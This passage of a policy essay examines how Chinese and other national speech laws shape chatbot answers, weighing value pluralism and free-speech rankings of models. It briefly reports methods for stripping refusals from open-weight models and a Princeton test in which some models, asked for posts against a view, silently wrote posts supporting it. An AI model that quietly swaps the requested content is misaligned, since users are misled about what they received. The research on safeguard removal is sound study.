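Many of these models are open-weight, so developers abroad can try to remove the rules' effects. *Refusal Steering* (2025) altered a Qwen model so that it answered political questions it had refused. Asked what young Chinese people think of their political system, the altered model gave a balanced answer rather than anti-Chinese propaganda. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) notes that anyone who runs an open-weight model can get around its safeguards, which would include refusals about politics.

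A developer can also train a new model on a Chinese model's answers. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how the San Francisco company CTGT did this with DeepSeek V4 Flash. The DeepSeek model's answer was that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model's answer was that evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". The restrictions did not carry over in tests with 152 pairs of prompts. But CTGT built the new model for financial work, tested only one pair of models, and can't explain why the restrictions disappeared.

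Colville and colleagues are less optimistic. They tested models from ten companies, including foreign ones that had built on Chinese weights, and found none completely free of official framing. Some developers had removed DeepSeek's refusals and assumed that this also removed the government's influence, but a model that stops refusing may give the official account instead, and these models still gave slanted answers.

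The restrictions sometimes returned. NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot for Muslim users, runs on a DeepSeek model. It gave a balanced answer in English about the history of Taiwan "as its own country", but when the testers misspelled "its" as "it's", it replied that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times. Colville and colleagues also cite research in which altered models became censored again after developers compressed them to run on cheaper hardware. Their own tests were qualitative, with a few attempts at each question, so they show that restrictions can return but not how often.

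Most developers who build on Chinese models may never try to remove the speech rules. Retraining costs money, and someone building a tool for factories has little reason to check how it answers questions about Xinjiang. Abeja, a Japanese company, built a model on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with a government grant. When asked in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, the model once replied in Chinese that it was "inclined to support the official position of the Chinese government." The EU's AI Act may also discourage retraining because, as Colville and colleagues read it, a company that substantially retrains a model takes on the heavier duties of a provider.

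Newer models may also be harder to correct. Qwen2.5 discussed the Tiananmen Square massacre in several languages, but Qwen3 refused questions that its predecessor had answered. CNAS, an American think tank, reviewed seven Chinese developers and likewise found that their models are becoming more aligned with the Communist Party (CNAS, 2026). The trend is not uniform, since Qwen 3.5 diverted far fewer answers in the CEIAS study than Kimi or DeepSeek.

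Open weights make it cheaper for governments and companies to remove another state's restrictions from a model, and also to add their own. Colville and colleagues report that Indian models built on DeepSeek refused to answer questions about Prime Minister Narendra Modi's democratic record. A model that an Emirati university built on Qwen2.5 described abuses in UAE-run prisons in Yemen when asked in English, but called the same information unreliable when asked in Arabic.

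### Whether China governs the users

For users abroad, the effective governance test is probably met on questions about China. Canadian law doesn't require Kimi to refuse help with a petition in Beijing. Moonshot's preference is harder to know, but the company wants paying customers overseas, and its international website gave balanced answers on some subjects where the downloadable model did not. Moonshot would have little reason to allow those answers if it wanted foreigners to read the official line.

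China's measures would let Moonshot publish a less restricted set of weights for export, so its decision to use one set for everyone resembles uniform compliance. A second set would add costs, and the company may also worry that people in China would download it.

Chinese law is still far from governing everyone, because it reaches foreign users mainly through Chinese developers. The argument that the strictest law governs everyone depends on companies around the world wanting to sell in the strict country. China has blocked ChatGPT since February 2023, so it can't threaten OpenAI with losing the Chinese market. A user in Chicago who dislikes Kimi's answer can ask ChatGPT, much as Karen Dawisha could take her book from Cambridge University Press to a publisher in New York.

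That choice depends on knowing which model is answering. Many Chinese models have licenses that let a company build on them without saying so. Qwen models were the base for 39% of the adapted models created on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, in the first half of 2025, according to Colville and colleagues. The coding company Cursor drew criticism in March 2026 for building its Composer 2 model on one of Moonshot's. Programmers may never ask a coding tool about Taiwan, but customers of a general chatbot built on an undisclosed Chinese model might, and they wouldn't know that a Chinese standard had shaped the reply.

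Price also limits the choice of model. GLM-5.2 cost about a sixth as much to run as comparable American models in July 2026, according to Lingua Sinica, and eight Chinese models were on OpenRouter's list of the most popular. Start-ups in Kenya, Uganda and Nigeria have built chatbots on Chinese models because the models are cheap and adaptable. A start-up can still choose an American model or pay to retrain a Chinese one, but its customers have to accept its choice.

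## What is at stake for value pluralism

Defamation law weighs a person's good name against other people's freedom to speak and to learn, and most people value both. Countries strike this balance differently, often for defensible reasons. If one country's balance spreads through a model that everyone uses, people elsewhere lose some information as well as the balance their own society chose.

### Berlin's idea

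The philosopher Isaiah Berlin gave the best-known account of how such decisions can differ without any of them being a mistake. He thought that there are many genuine values and that they often conflict. Mercy can conflict with justice, or liberty with equality, even when nobody has misunderstood either value. He also called values incommensurable, by which he seems to have meant that they have no common unit of measurement and that none always takes priority. He rejected the view he called monism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a monist believes that every genuine question has one true answer, that there is a dependable way to find it, and that all the true answers are compatible.

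Under value pluralism, no formula can determine how many damaged reputations a legislature should accept to expose one bribe. A country that makes publishers prove truth and one that makes plaintiffs prove falsity may both be weighing the right things. Scholars disagree about whether Berlin thought people could still compare values in a particular case or could only choose between them. The first reading fits what courts do, since judges explain their decisions when they weigh privacy against the public's interest in knowing.

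Critics have long called value pluralism relativism under another name. Berlin replied that a relativist treats moral differences like a preference for white or black coffee, which leaves nothing to discuss. He believed that people can understand values they don't live by, and that humanity shares a core of basic values, which is why people agree that slavery is wrong. A pluralist can therefore accept that Germany protects reputation more than the United States does, and still condemn a law that imprisons people for criticizing a king. The criticism persists because Berlin never fully explained how values could be both human creations and objective.

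Value pluralism also differs from variety of opinion. People may disagree about whether a minister took a bribe, but that is a question of fact with one true answer. Deciding whether a newspaper should print the accusation before anyone can prove it involves a conflict of values. Ten chatbots may make ten different guesses about the bribe while their makers all share one view of when to publish such accusations.

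### Between countries and within them

Pluralism between countries means that each society can balance reputation, dignity and free speech in its own way. Isaiah Berlin sympathized with the German philosopher Herder's complaint that Rome had wiped out the cultures of Asia Minor, which might have contributed something valuable. Pluralism within a country means that minorities and dissenters can speak and be informed, even against the wishes of the majority or the government.

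A world can have variety among countries without much choice for individuals, or the reverse. If 200 governments each censored in their own way, countries would differ a great deal, but their citizens would have hardly any choice. If every country adopted the First Amendment, dissenters would gain protection, but no society could decide to protect reputation more than the First Amendment allows.

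Philosophers disagree about whether pluralism gives any reason to protect dissenters everywhere. John Gray argued that if values have no fixed ranking, liberalism has no authority over all societies. George Crowder and William Galston have tried to reconcile pluralism with liberalism. A narrower argument avoids much of this dispute. Respect for national choice depends on some freedom inside the country, because a law is a society's own choice only if its people were free to argue for a different one. For example, nobody can know how Thais would weigh the king's dignity against free speech while critics of the king risk prison.

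Even in a democracy, the law is an imperfect guide to what people value. Americans have the world's strongest constitutional protection for speech, but Reason reports that they ranked ninth in public support for free speech in surveys of 33 countries by The Future of Free Speech.

### Three kinds of pluralism for a model

Suppose two newspapers in country A publish leaked bank records suggesting that a port contractor paid the transport minister's brother. The minister denies wrongdoing, and no court has examined the records. A user then asks a chatbot whether the minister is corrupt.

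*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes three ways a model could respect different values. Under Overton pluralism, named after the Overton window, the range of views a society finds acceptable, the model gives all the reasonable answers to a question, separately or combined in a single reply. Here the chatbot would describe the records, the denial, any innocent explanation for the payments and the lack of a court ruling.

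Under steerable pluralism, the model faithfully adopts a perspective when asked, such as that of the opposition or the minister's lawyer. Under distributional pluralism, its answers match the spread of views in a population. If 70% of country A's residents thought the minister was innocent, the model would give that answer about 70% of the time. This is useful for simulating an opinion poll, but it's a poor way to answer a question about bank records. A government that controlled the news could change the model's answer by shifting public opinion.

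Each of the three requires somebody to decide which answers are reasonable, who may steer the model, or which population counts. If country A's law removes the bank records from the set of reasonable answers, the minister's denial and the innocent explanation remain. Together they look like a balanced reply, which could mislead the user more than a refusal would.

Research from 2026 has made more progress on producing several views than on deciding which to include. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites the argument that ordinary training is compatible with Overton pluralism, because longer answers usually contain a few perspectives. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to give several defensible views, whereas an earlier method needed a main model, extra models for particular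 communities and another to summarize their answers. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) connects this work to Berlin's idea by starting from the premise that human values are incommensurable. It calls for systems that represent conflicting moral outlooks instead of trying to eliminate the disagreement.

*Whose Alignment?* (2026) examined how well models applied the policies of different organizations, and it suggests that accurate results may not show how closely a model followed a policy. In one area of work, models reached similarly accurate results even though their decision processes differed greatly in how closely they followed the policy. Similarly, two chatbots could give identical cautious answers about the minister, one to be fair to an accused person and the other because its maker feared a lawsuit.

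### Scores for laws and models

*That Violates My Policies* (The Future of Free Speech, October 2025) is the broadest comparison of AI speech laws and company practice. It ranked the laws of six jurisdictions. According to Lawfare, the ranking covered general AI rules and laws on copyright, defamation, disinformation, hate speech and explicit content. The United States scored 93.8%, the EU 91.3%, Brazil 85.8%, South Korea 70.0%, India 58.5% and China 12.0%. The Future of Free Speech faulted the EU for broad hate speech rules, South Korea for strict use of defamation law, and India for the risk that platforms remove lawful speech.

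These scores measure how well a country protects speech rather than how well it balances speech against other values. South Korea may have lost points partly for giving more weight to reputation, which a pluralist could regard as reasonable. China's score is harder to defend that way, because its rules protect the state from its own citizens. Germany and the United States also differ sharply on fault and proof in defamation law, which the 2.5-point gap between the United States and the EU barely reflects.

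The think tank's benchmark, international human rights law, leaves states room to balance speech and reputation differently. They may restrict speech to protect reputations if the restriction is clear, necessary and proportionate, but according to the Oversight Board, they may not punish people for criticizing the authorities. This is close to the shared minimum, with room for variation above it, that Berlin's view requires.

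To assess models, the think tank's staff answered 27 questions about each company and invited the companies to comment. The maximum score was 66 points, of which 16 depended on how the model responded to 64 controversial but lawful prompts, 24 for arguments and 40 for Facebook posts. The other 50 points covered matters such as written policies, openness about training, support for many languages and whether the weights were public.

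| Model | Overall score | Arguments provided | Facebook posts written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 65.2% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 60.3% | 100% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.6% | 100% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.4% | 100% | 85% |
| Llama 4 | 57.9% | 100% | 93% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 45.8% | 100% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31.5% | 79% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 21.9% | 75% | 40% |

The overall score is a poor predictor of how often a model will answer a user. Mistral's model ranked sixth but answered more prompts than GPT-5, Claude or Gemini. DeepSeek's model and GPT-5 each answered 80% of prompts, though DeepSeek's overall score was about half of GPT-5's. But both Chinese models refused some requests for arguments, always on subjects sensitive in China.

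The results provide even less evidence about the minister. One topic was whether Jair Bolsonaro, Brazil's former president, belonged in jail, but the researchers deliberately left out anything that could create legal liability. A model could therefore have received a perfect score and still refused to discuss unproven corruption allegations. The researchers also asked each question only once, in English.

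The Future of Free Speech's *AI Laws and Chatbots Face a Global Free Speech Test* (2025) also describes a separate test by Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University, who turned American news into opinion questions and asked models for answers and for social media posts on each side. No model refused outright, but when asked for posts against a given view, some models wrote posts supporting it 22% of the time, without telling users about the switch.

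### The minister under four arrangements

In a hypothetical case, country A's law treats repeating an allegation as making it, and requires the company to prove the allegation is true. Country B's law allows a fair report of what the newspapers published.

| Arrangement | What users read about the minister | Pluralism between countries | Pluralism within countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform compliance with the strictest law | Nothing about the bank records, in either country | Low; country B loses its choice | Low for critics, though it protects people from smears |
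| Local compliance | Nothing in country A; the records and the denial in country B | High | Depends on each government |
| One company standard | The same answer everywhere, as the company decides | Low | High if the standard is open and country A doesn't block it |
| Many competing models | Different answers from different models | Medium | High for people who can switch and know to do so |

People in country B lose the most under uniform compliance. They voted for an open press, but they cannot restore the model's answer by voting. Exiles from country A who live there also lose the answer, though they may have moved partly to be able to discuss such subjects. If the model has to satisfy many strict laws at once, no society chose the combined result. Nicolas Suzor, an Oversight Board member, argues in *An Export We Don't Want* that models already reflect repressive countries' restrictions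 and so limit everyone's expression. The board's study supports his claim about the pattern of refusals but does not establish the cause.

Strict rules are easier to justify when the accused person is weak. Suppose the politician leads the opposition and the two newspapers belong to the government's friends. A chatbot that repeats "credible reports" then helps the government destroy a critic, whereas a rule requiring proof protects that critic. People wronged by a chatbot may also have no effective remedy at home. As of October 2025, The Future of Free Speech knew of no American court that had awarded damages for defamation by AI. Someone living under slow or corrupt courts may have even less chance, so a foreign rule that makes models careful everywhere could be their only protection.

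Berlin held that the first public obligation is to avoid extremes of suffering. That is a good reason for AI models to be cautious worldwide when a false accusation might lead neighbors to attack a private person. It is a much weaker reason for them to hide bank records from people who want to know how a minister awards contracts.

Readers in country A are no worse off under local compliance than under uniform compliance, and readers in country B get their answer. The main loser is the minister, whose reputation abroad still suffers. If country A has free elections and independent courts, local compliance respects a decision that the people there can change.

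If country A jails its critics, local compliance means the company helps impose the government's line on the people who most need other information. A government version of the chatbot, like the one planned for the Emirates, could go further and present that line as the chatbot's own answer. Companies can reply that leaving the country would help nobody. A chatbot that says nothing about the minister can still teach a resident how auditors detect bribery, and a state-approved replacement might not. This argument is a fair defense of obeying a narrow ban, but a weak defense of offering a product that praises the government.

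A dissenter in country A might do better if the company applied one standard everywhere. Suppose the company always reports allegations that two independent news organizations have published, along with the denial. The dissenter then gets the same answer as everyone else, at least until country A blocks the service. People everywhere can read the rule and criticize it, and no government can quietly make an exception for its friends.

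But the company would also overrule a democratic country A that had good reasons to protect reputation more. Its standard may not last. In The Future of Free Speech's tests, Google's models went from answering 46% of prompts in February 2024 to 91% in 2025, and Anthropic's from 36% to 73%. Users gained from those changes, but nobody outside the companies voted for them, and later changes could reverse them. None of the companies with rules on hate speech or disinformation clearly explained what legitimate aim the rules served.

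If a company applies one standard worldwide, pressure from any government, including the American one, could also change its answers in other countries. In July 2025 the White House ordered federal agencies to use their purchasing to promote AI it considered "objective". A year later, according to Calvert's *Chilling Political Dissent* (2026), the FTC asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about models that companies secretly train to produce "ideologically motivated distortions". Calvert calls the FTC's concern speculative but the Oversight Board's findings a real problem.

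Competition between models offers some protection against this, because a user refused by one model could often have succeeded with another. In the Oversight Board's test, Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59% of requests for flyers and poems criticizing the restrictive countries, while Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. GPT-5.2 refused about as often for open countries (23%) as for restrictive ones (24%).

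That protection depends on companies making separate decisions. If five companies each have a 60% chance of dropping the answer about the minister, and they decide independently, the chance that all five drop it is about 8%. If all five receive the same letter from her lawyers and react the same way, the chance is closer to 60%. Competition also does little to help someone facing a false accusation, because they have to complain to every company and can't recall copies of an open-weight model.

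In the minister's case, local compliance combined with real competition does the least damage to either kind of pluralism, if country A is free enough for its law to count as a choice. If it isn't, an open company standard serves residents better, as long as they can access it. A private person has a stronger claim to worldwide protection than the minister does, at least from accusations that are plainly false.

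### What notices, corrections and choice can repair

Under any of these arrangements, companies could reduce the damage by telling users when an answer leaves something out. The Oversight Board wants companies to notify users whenever a law, a company policy, a government request or informal pressure has affected an answer, and to name the country and the restriction where relevant. OpenAI has promised something similar for omissions that the law requires. Meta already tells users when it has removed a post at a government's request, so such notices are practical for social media.

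Chatbot notices have the same problems as OpenAI's promise in the mayor's case. The company may not know why its model left something out, and a notice about a named person hints at the accusation, so country A could forbid it. The Oversight Board also wants companies to disclose how they respond to government requests that affect their models. Companies could publish yearly totals by country without naming anyone. Researchers could then see that country A had demanded hundreds of changes about officials, but the person asking about the minister would still not know that an answer was missing.

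When a model has overstated what its sources support, the best remedy is a narrow correction, which preserves more information than a deletion and serves both reputation and free speech. For example, the company can change the chatbot's statement "the minister took bribes" to "two newspapers reported payments to the minister's brother, which she says had nothing to do with her". The new sentence is fairer to the minister and more useful to the reader.

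Yet the corrected sentence would still break country A's law, which treats reporting the allegation as making it. Someone would also have to follow the case and update the sentence if, for example, a court cleared the minister or a third newspaper found more payments, whereas deleting it would require no further work. A regulator that wanted narrow corrections would probably have to protect companies that make them promptly, or deletion would remain the safer choice.

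Companies could put steerable pluralism into practice by letting users choose through a setting. One reader might ask to see unproven allegations with their sources, another might prefer only what courts have established, and neither would have to accept the other's choice. But a government can order the company to disable the setting, and many people will never change the default. Someone using a bank's or a school's chatbot may have no setting to change.

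The choice also gives no say to the person the answer is about. A reader who asks for unproven allegations accepts the risk of believing something false, but if an allegation is false, the minister bears most of the harm, and she can't choose other readers' settings. Societies therefore need some common rule about reputation, however much freedom they give each reader.
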